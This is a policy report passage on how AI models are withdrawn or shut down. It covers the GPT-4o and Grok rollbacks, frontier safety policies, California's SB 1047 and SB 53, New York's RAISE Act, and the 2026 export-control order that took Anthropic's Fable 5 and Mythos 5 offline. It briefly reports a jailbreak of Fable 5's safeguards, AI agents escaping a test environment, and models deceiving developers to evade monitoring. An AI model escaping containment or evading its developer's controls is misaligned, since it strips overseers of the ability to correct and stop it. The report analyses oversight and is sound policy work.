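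Outside pressure has not settled the matter either. On January 26, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly dealt with the risks of adding Grok to its network (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The outcome was still pending in December, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would struggle to monitor a service with tens of millions of users, whatever controls it had.

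### When users want the old model back

O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once customers depended on it. OpenAI encountered such dependence in August 2025, in a case unrelated to safety. On Thursday, August 7, it introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that by Sunday, chief executive Sam Altman had said that GPT-4o would return and that it was a mistake to suddenly remove models people relied on in their work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that Altman announced its restoration on Tuesday.

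These users had a newer model from the same company, but it did not replace the old one for them. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming. Altman said that people's attachment to particular models seemed stronger than their attachment to earlier technology. A fallback system that performs well on tests may therefore be a poor substitute, at least for some people.

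OpenAI tried again to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in January 2026, this time giving about two weeks' notice before the February 13 removal date. It did not change API access for developers at that point. Users protested again (Fortune, 2026). By then Altman was saying that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" and had become something to worry about.

The model that users protested to keep in August was one whose April update OpenAI had rolled back for flattery. The version that returned did not include that update. But OpenAI had concluded in the spring that user feedback can favor agreeable replies, and the same bias could affect protests over a withdrawal. The models that are hardest to withdraw may include some for which users' attachment is itself the problem.

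The August reversal is weaker evidence of how a company would behave in an emergency. OpenAI had no safety reason to keep GPT-4o offline, so it could restore the model with little downside. A company facing evidence of serious harm would presumably keep a model offline longer, though it would face the same complaints, and probably more of them if it had to act without notice.

### How far the episodes carry over to serious dangers

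Developers can already throttle, suspend and roll back models, and the GPT-4o and July 2025 Grok cases suggest that a willing company can do so within hours or days. That is too slow for some of the dangers that shutdown laws are meant to address. A company can apologize for an embarrassment such as sixteen hours of hateful posts, but a model that gives someone a workable pathogen design may do its damage in a single reply.

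Detection was also unusually easy. Grok posted its output in public, and ChatGPT's users could see that it was flattering them. Someone using a model to plan an attack has no reason to complain about the answers, so the developer would have to find the misuse through its own monitoring. These episodes best show how long developers take to act after detecting a problem, but in such a case detection could take longer than the response.

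None of the companies refused outright to act. xAI came closest in January 2026, when it acted slowly and left large gaps, and that was also the one episode in which the harm continued. This suggests, though only from a single case, that a developer's willingness to use its controls matters more than whether it has them. No episode involved a complete shutdown of a widely used model, or a model that tried to prevent its own restriction.

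### What companies have promised

For more serious dangers, many companies have published safety policies setting out when they would stop developing or deploying a model. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting deployment plans: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Eight set conditions for halting development.

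Developers usually promise to stop deploying a model if it acquires a dangerous capability before they have suitable safeguards. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reached the "High" threshold for biology if it could give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promised not to deploy such a model until the company had "sufficiently minimized" the risk. The policy required safeguards even during development for a model at the "Critical" level, which includes being able to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Meta said it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. xAI was more guarded, describing thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize."

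These commitments are better suited to deciding whether to release a model than whether to withdraw one. Many of the policies also call for evaluations after release, so a company could discover that a model already in use had crossed a threshold. But the thresholds mostly describe a model's capabilities. If criminals find a way around a released model's safeguards, the safeguards have become less effective, while the model's capabilities may be the same as when the company measured them before launch. A policy built on capability thresholds needs a separate rule for that situation.

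The thresholds mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape control. They do not cover a sycophantic chatbot or a flood of sexualized images, so they would not have helped with the episodes above either. Cohere's policy did list child sexual exploitation as a risk, but it was one of the three policies, along with Magic's and NVIDIA's, that set no conditions for halting deployment plans.

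Companies also judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed and approved the descriptions of possible harm on which the thresholds are based. All twelve policies in METR's comparison had some provision for accountability, a category that includes both internal and external oversight. But intending to involve outsiders is much weaker than giving them the power to stop a model.

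METR identified nine elements that the policies tend to share, and a tested means of withdrawing a released model was not among them, though individual companies may well rehearse a shutdown. METR did find that the policies commonly include testing models' capabilities, but a company can do this thoroughly without checking how long it would take to turn a model off.

All twelve companies also said they would update their policies over time. That is sensible while the science is immature, but it lets a company loosen a commitment before it becomes hard to keep. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized four companies for retreating from their pause commitments, and all four are among the nine with conditions for halting deployment plans.

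## California's "full shutdown" bill of 2024 and the laws that followed

In their voluntary safety policies, companies rarely promise a tested way to withdraw a released model. In August 2024, California's Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. California and New York have since enacted laws aimed at the same developers and many of the same dangers, but neither law requires developers to have this shutdown capability.

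### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and to expensive modifications of such models. The most advanced models of mid-2024 were trained with roughly a tenth of that computation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), so the bill was aimed mostly at the next generation.

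The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every covered model and derivative the developer controls. Derivatives include exact copies, copies given a modest amount of further training, and copies combined with other software. A company that closed its public service but let its employees keep using the model would not have met this definition.

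The bill would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a model. Requiring this before training makes sense because a model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of their test environment in July 2026. But the bill did not define "promptly." OpenAI took about a day to roll back GPT-4o, and a company and a prosecutor could easily disagree about whether that is prompt. The bill also did not require developers to rehearse a shutdown, although an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year from 2026.

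The bill also required developers to write a safety protocol describing in detail when they would carry out a full shutdown. They had to publish a redacted copy and show the state's attorney general the full version on request. Developers could choose the conditions for a shutdown but then had to follow them. This made the requirement considerably stronger than a voluntary policy, though developers could still revise their protocols.

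Under the bill, no official could order a shutdown directly. It forbade developers to offer a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and it let the attorney general sue over violations. The June version listed a court-ordered full shutdown and deletion of the model's weights among the remedies. The final version listed neither, but it allowed injunctions and any other relief a court found appropriate. A judge could probably still have taken a model offline, though a lawsuit would have been a slow way to respond to an emergency.

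Enforcement of the capability duty was weak for another reason. Wiener's amendments of August 2024 limited civil penalties to violations that caused actual harm or an imminent risk, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. A developer that never built a way to shut its model down would therefore have paid no penalty until this caused harm or an imminent risk. The attorney general could apparently have sought an injunction earlier, but only after learning, perhaps from an audit, that the capability was missing.

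### One response for every danger

A full shutdown was the only emergency response in the bill. The bill did not mention throttling, suspending some users, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version. Developers could take any of these measures, and they had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place, but the bill gave no guidance on which measure suited which danger.

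A company could have complied with the bill by building one switch that stopped everything. If a limited danger then arose, such as a few customers misusing the model, the company might have had to choose between stopping the model for everyone and leaving it alone.

The bill addressed disruption in a single sentence, which required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on safety, health or the economy in the state. If a hospital network relied on a model that had started helping people attack power stations, the developer would have had to consider the hospitals, but it would have had no duty to warn them, agree on a fallback system with them or keep a list of users to exempt. Most of these measures have to be arranged before a shutdown.

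The same sentence refers to shutting down "particular" derivatives, which suggests that the drafters imagined stopping some copies and sparing others. But the bill defined a full shutdown as covering every copy the developer controls. A developer could have spared the hospitals' copy, but the bill neither named such a partial shutdown nor required anyone to prepare for one.

### The duty on computing clusters

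SB 1047 placed a parallel duty on companies that operate large computing clusters, meaning groups of connected machines that can be used to train AI and can perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that minimum would reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cloud company would have had to check the customer's identity and purpose, keep records, and be able to promptly shut down the machines the customer was using. In the June version of the bill, the shutdown requirement applied only to machines used to train a covered model. The final text extended it to machines used to "train or operate" models under the customer's control, which would have let the cloud company stop a model whose developer could not or would not shut it down.

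Unlike developers, cluster operators could be fined before any harm occurred. But the fines were small for companies of this size, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a $10 million cap on related violations. The bill also did not say when an operator should use its switch.

### Why the duty came to cover only the developer's own copies

Early drafts defined a full shutdown more broadly. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by thezvi, shows that the original definition covered copies on computers in the possession of "a person," which on its face included anyone who had downloaded the model. An amendment replaced "a person" with the original developer and cluster operators, and added an exception for copies under licenses that the developer had not negotiated individually. Thezvi thought the intention had always been to spare developers responsibility for other people's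 copies.

The California Chamber of Commerce still objected that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control, which would discourage them from releasing weights. It also found the new exception needlessly hard to interpret. Wiener replied that the provision applied only to models in the developer's possession and promised to clarify this, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

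In June 2024 the Assembly's privacy committee rewrote the definition of "full shutdown." The new definition excluded derivatives outside the developer's control and let developers put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than in the model itself. The committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch." The final text also added "controlled by a developer" to covered models, which removed most of the remaining doubt about whether the requirement applied to models outside the developer's control.

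This was probably the only workable version. An open-weight developer cannot stop copies running on other people's computers, and a switch built into the model would be a poor substitute because anyone with the weights can modify them. A duty to stop every copy would in practice have banned releasing the weights of models above the threshold.

### What a shutdown duty does about open weights

Under this narrower duty, a company could comply with SB 1047's shutdown provision by being able to turn off its own servers. Doing so would stop a model kept on those servers almost everywhere, but if the company had published the weights of an equally capable model, thousands of other people could continue to run it after a "full shutdown" as the bill defined it.

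The duty on cluster operators would have closed part of this gap, because it applied to models under a customer's control regardless of who developed them. But it took effect only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. Someone running a downloaded copy on a few rented machines would have used far less.

A shutdown duty that covers only the copies a company controls does little to discourage it from releasing weights. It might even encourage release slightly, since the company would be responsible for fewer copies, but the effect is probably small because turning off one's own servers is not very expensive. The pressure on open-weight developers came from other parts of SB 1047. The ban on offering a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm also covered risks from derivatives, including copies that other people had retrained cheaply. Tech Policy Press'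 *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* objected to a further requirement for protections against misuse and modification, arguing that developers of open models have limited control over what others do with them.

That objection is correct about control, but it also explains why a law might treat the release of weights as a special decision. The last chance to prevent a danger from an open-weight model comes before publication, so a shutdown duty can cover these models only if it includes a separate rule about release. Any such rule has a drawback, because outside researchers and smaller companies benefit from inspecting and adapting open models.

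A company also achieves less by shutting down a closed model when people can use open-weight models instead. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

If a developer withdraws a model because any model that capable would be dangerous, it may gain only a few months before people can download a similar one. That could be enough time to repair vulnerable software, but probably not to prepare for a new biological threat. The length of the delay matters much less when the danger is a fault in one particular model, such as a tendency to evade its developer's controls, because shutting down that model removes the fault even if an equally capable open model exists.

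### The arguments over the bill and the veto

Supporters presented SB 1047 as modest. It applied only to developers that could spend $100 million on computing power for one model, and the Assembly committee argued that the required risk assessments broadly matched what these companies already claimed to do. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* added that the law already required developers to take reasonable care, and that the bill mostly clarified this duty while letting them design the details. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and Wiener argued that lawmakers too often wait for a technology to cause harm before acting.

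Opponents thought the bill regulated the wrong thing. Tech Policy Press pointed out that most federal AI bills concerned how people deploy and use AI, whereas SB 1047 put duties on development. The Chamber of Commerce wanted liability to rest with the user who intended harm, because a developer could not foresee or block every misuse. This principle is reasonable when the user can be found and can pay for the damage, but it offers little protection against a mass-casualty attack.

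In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill. He objected to using cost and computing power to decide which models it covered, because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous and the public might get "a false sense of security." He also thought the bill should consider whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Finally, he wanted regulation based on empirical evidence about AI systems and their capabilities.

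Newsom's objection about model size was partly right. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, so the law would not have covered a dangerous model that cost less. But that is a reason to add rules for smaller models, and Newsom gave no evidence that regulating the largest ones first would make people complacent.

Newsom's argument about context suits a model that helps run a power grid. It works less well for weapons, because someone can ask for help with one in an ordinary chat, where nothing about the setting looks risky. The deeper disagreement was about evidence. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted the rules to follow from demonstrated risks. The committee had quoted an opposing warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that regulation would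 almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm.

Newsom did not mention the shutdown duty. His complaint that SB 1047 ignored context could have applied to it, because a full shutdown stops harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

### What California kept in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and policy experts, whose June 2025 report emphasized transparency and incident reporting. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the report's approach. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection announced an amendment that would have required developers to disclose whether they could fully shut down a model under their control. The amendment exempted open-weight models. The committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) stressed that companies would only have to disclose whether they had the capability, and would not be required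 to have it.

Lawmakers removed even the shutdown disclosure before the final vote. By September, they had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes, which included dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and simplifying the disclosures. It does not explain why the shutdown disclosure was removed. Cost is very unlikely to have been the reason, since the question could have been answered in one sentence.

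Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) summarized the law's "safety" element as a new way for companies and the public to report incidents. The law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but the company decides whether that response includes a shutdown.

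A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Under the narrow definition of a critical safety incident, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can qualify even if nobody is hurt.

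SB 53 could still make some shutdown promises enforceable. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, including any commitment in it to withdraw a dangerous model. The developer can remove such a commitment if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Because of the possible penalty, a cautious lawyer might advise against making the commitment at all.

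### New York follows California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the state legislature passed it in June 2025. That version required independent audits and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and approved the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

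The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53, including the published framework and the penalty for breaking it. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours from when a developer determines that one has occurred or has good reason to believe so. SB 1047 had used the same period. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This is the closest the law comes to a power to keep a model off the market, but a developer can meet the requirement by filing its ownership and contact details, even if its model is dangerous.

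| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (as amended 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |
| Independent audits | Every year | No | No |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Stated conditions for shutdown | Required | Not required | Not required |
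| Maximum penalty for developers | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both laws make limited use of the idea that responses should match the severity of the risk. Their opening findings call for developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks," and their frameworks may include several tiers of risk thresholds. Neither law requires tiers or specifies what a company should do when a model reaches one.

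### Which duties pass

The duties that survived in California and New York mostly require companies to describe what they do and report what goes wrong. Those that were dropped would have required particular capabilities, brought in independent auditors or restricted the release of a dangerous model. Industry pressure was part of the reason. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the cuts in New York to a conflict between technology companies and sponsors who wanted stronger rules. In California, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed even the weaker SB 53, which Anthropic supported.

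These outcomes are fairly weak evidence that a shutdown duty cannot pass. California's Legislature approved one in 2024, and the governor did not object to it when he vetoed the bill. The main complaint about the duty concerned open weights, and amendments largely resolved it. New York is not an independent test, because Hochul and the lawmakers rewrote its law to resemble California's. The two states' laws may lack a shutdown duty simply because both states turned from prescribing safeguards to requiring transparency.

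The removal of the disclosure requirement in 2025 is harder to explain this way, since the requirement was itself a transparency measure. It would also have been useful, because without it a state official who receives an urgent incident report may have to ask the company whether it can stop the model.

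## The 2026 US export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline

Neither California nor New York gave its officials the power to take a frontier model offline, but in June 2026 the federal government took two Anthropic models offline using export rules meant to keep militarily useful technology from foreign rivals. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market.

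### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share one underlying model, and Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and when its classifiers caught a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend important software.

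Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Fortune (2026) reports that officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or remove the models. According to a source familiar with the company, cited in the same report, officials had given no earlier warning. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after the deadline the Anthropic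 source described. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington the following week. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios reported the next day that other agencies had judged it safe, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had yet to agree. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30.

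| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Release | The public | Glasswing members |
| June 12 | Commerce Department's order | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Second letter | No customers | Approved US organizations |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the controls | No customers yet | Approved US organizations |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | The public | Approved US organizations, with wider access under discussion |

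### How an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organization not incorporated in the United States.

Blocking users by location would not have satisfied the order. A Canadian engineer working in San Francisco would still have had access, and so would anyone abroad who used a virtual private network to appear to be in America. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited regulation, points out that an account requires little more than an email address and a registration form, which does not ask for nationality. Anthropic would have had to collect and check identity documents from a huge number of people. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties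 for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Because the order took effect immediately, turning both models off was the only safe way to comply that evening.

The June 26 letter shows that a narrower order was possible. It let approved organizations give their foreign employees access, so Anthropic only had to know which organization an account belonged to, which companies already record for their business customers. Anthropic therefore lacked a milder option on June 12 partly because Commerce had based the order on a characteristic that Anthropic's systems did not record.

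A ban that applied only to foreigners would also have given poor protection. American criminals could have kept using the jailbreak, and an American could have passed the model's answers to someone abroad. Any protection the order provided came mostly from the fact that Anthropic could not apply it only to foreigners.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model withdrawn from everyone and used export law to do it. Some of what officials told reporters supports this. One told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model needed to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defenses (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). But officials may instead have been in a hurry and used the quickest power available without thinking much about how Anthropic would comply.

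### What the shutdown cost

The most specific complaint came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It sued the government on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential." Plaintiffs have reason to describe harm in strong terms, and Legion could still use Opus 4.8. Its loss was probably the difference between Opus 4.8 and a model that had been on sale for three days, though that difference may still matter a great deal to a small company with fast-moving competitors.

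The order also interrupted safety work. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was evaluating the two models when it lost access. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that barring Anthropic's foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted those employees for Mythos 5.

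Cybersecurity professionals objected most loudly. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organized an open letter calling for the order's reversal, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the government had taken the best tools from people who protect networks while attackers kept theirs. They also feared that other developers might try to avoid a similar order by removing abilities that defenders rely on. Repairing a software flaw and exploiting it both start with finding it, so a company cannot easily remove one use and keep the other.

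There is little evidence of how much defensive work the outage prevented. Nobody has published a count of the vulnerabilities that went unrepaired, and the models were offline for less than three weeks. Glasswing members could presumably return to Mythos Preview, the model they had used before June 9, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models. Anthropic had told them to expect Mythos 5 to be comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. The order would have been far more disruptive if it had come a year after release, with the model built into many companies' products.

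The damage to confidence abroad may last longer. CEPA, a research institute that works on transatlantic policy, argues that allied governments have learned that Washington can cut off their AI tools without warning. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, writes that past strict controls on technologies such as night vision and encryption pushed buyers toward foreign alternatives and encouraged other countries to develop them. He also considers unregulated access to AI models dangerous, and doubts that any level of control is clearly right.

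### Two accounts of the danger

The government never published its evidence, and Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the government's position. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Senior officials called the order a last resort.

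The order also followed suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call," S&P Global (2026) reports.

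These two concerns call for different responses. A way around Fable 5's safeguards is a reason to restrict Fable 5, but it gives nothing new to Mythos 5 users, who already had the model without those safeguards. An intruder using Mythos 5 would be a reason to check or suspend that model's small group of users, but would hardly justify cutting off the public from Fable 5. Even with good evidence for both concerns, officials could have addressed each more narrowly than by banning both models for all foreigners.

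Anthropic described the jailbreak as minor. In its statement on the day of the order, the company said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a small number of simple, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports fuller tests, which found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. The company concluded that the jailbreak had not exposed any of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual.

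Outside specialists who commented publicly mostly agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, read Amazon's findings and said they showed ordinary defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Her review was not fully independent, because Anthropic had given her the findings and asked for an assessment. But she also serves on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department. Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models.

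On the public evidence, Anthropic's argument about this jailbreak is stronger than the government's. Withdrawing a model does little good if weaker models still on sale can do the same thing. The government could have made a stronger case by pointing to the risk of future jailbreaks. Anthropic itself said that no developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress toward one in a brief test before the launch. Given how good the model was at hacking without its safeguards, an official might reasonably prefer to act before someone found a universal jailbreak.

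But the same argument could have been made on June 9, after the US government had helped test the safeguards. It also applies to other companies' models with similar abilities, which the government reportedly had no plans to restrict. Anthropic was already in court with the administration over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, so many observers suspected a political motive. The available evidence doesn't show whether they were right, but a published standard would have made the suspicion easier to dismiss.

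### Whether using a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this through published rules. It can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public comment.

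Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming specific customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore describes the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented. The order applied to every foreign national in the world and covered a product that had been under no export restriction until that day.

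Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither ground obviously fits the order. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using the second, which concerns a limited group of countries, to require licenses worldwide.

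The order reaches ordinary users only if the model counts as controlled technology and a user's access to it counts as an export. The first condition is doubtful because the rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. A Biden-era rule had controlled model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it in 2025. The rules also exempt software that is already widely available, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this exemption a plausible defense for Anthropic.

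The second point is harder for the government. Under the rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This fits a foreign employee who handles the weights, but a customer only sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model.

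BIS had taken a similar view of cloud software, advising in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power.

One possible reply from Commerce relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If users can copy a model's abilities this way, access begins to resemble a release. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports.

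Rozenshtein raises a more promising theory, that the export is the model's answer rather than the model itself. An answer that explains how to carry out a cyberattack might contain information needed to use controlled hacking tools, and it plainly reaches the user. But this theory supports blocking dangerous answers much better than it supports banning the model. To justify the ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch those answers. Rozenshtein considers the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face, but the facts murky.

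Members of Congress from both parties also questioned the process, and four of them wrote to Lutnick on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice procedure that the statute sets for emerging technologies, what tests it had relied on and what would persuade it to lift the order. Kessler told the House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and that BIS did not need one. It is uncertain whether this case would have met the conditions for an emergency order in the later AI Kill Switch Act from Ted Lieu, one of the four signatories.

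Legion's lawsuit put the legal theory before a federal court, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. A judge may therefore never rule on it, and the threat of another order remains useful to the government. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary review process that President Trump had set up on June 2. By then, OpenAI had limited the release of its most advanced model after the White House raised similar concerns. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review process, which officials reportedly finalized in August but did not publish, is voluntary in name only.

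The government used export law to shut the models down very quickly, without a new statute. The law's weakness is that it controls who receives a technology, but the alleged danger was something the model could do for anyone. Anthropic also had no published test to meet to bring its models back online.

### The terms of return

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained, working closely with the government, to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would resist others.

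This fallback to an older model appears to have worked as a condition of return, though no public document formally makes it one. Lutnick based the June 30 decision on the risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The new classifier was the main change to Fable 5 that Anthropic had announced since the order. Mythos 5 had returned on different terms, with access limited to a list of approved users that Lutnick could change at any time (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)).

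Anthropic also promised to give designated government agencies earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It agreed to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It offered dedicated staff and computing power for joint research, and agreed to work toward a voluntary industry-wide security standard. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

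Most of these commitments concern future models and would not have made Fable 5 safer on July 1. Early testing would help only if officials and the company agreed beforehand on what result should delay a release. The government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but that did not prevent the dispute three days after launch.

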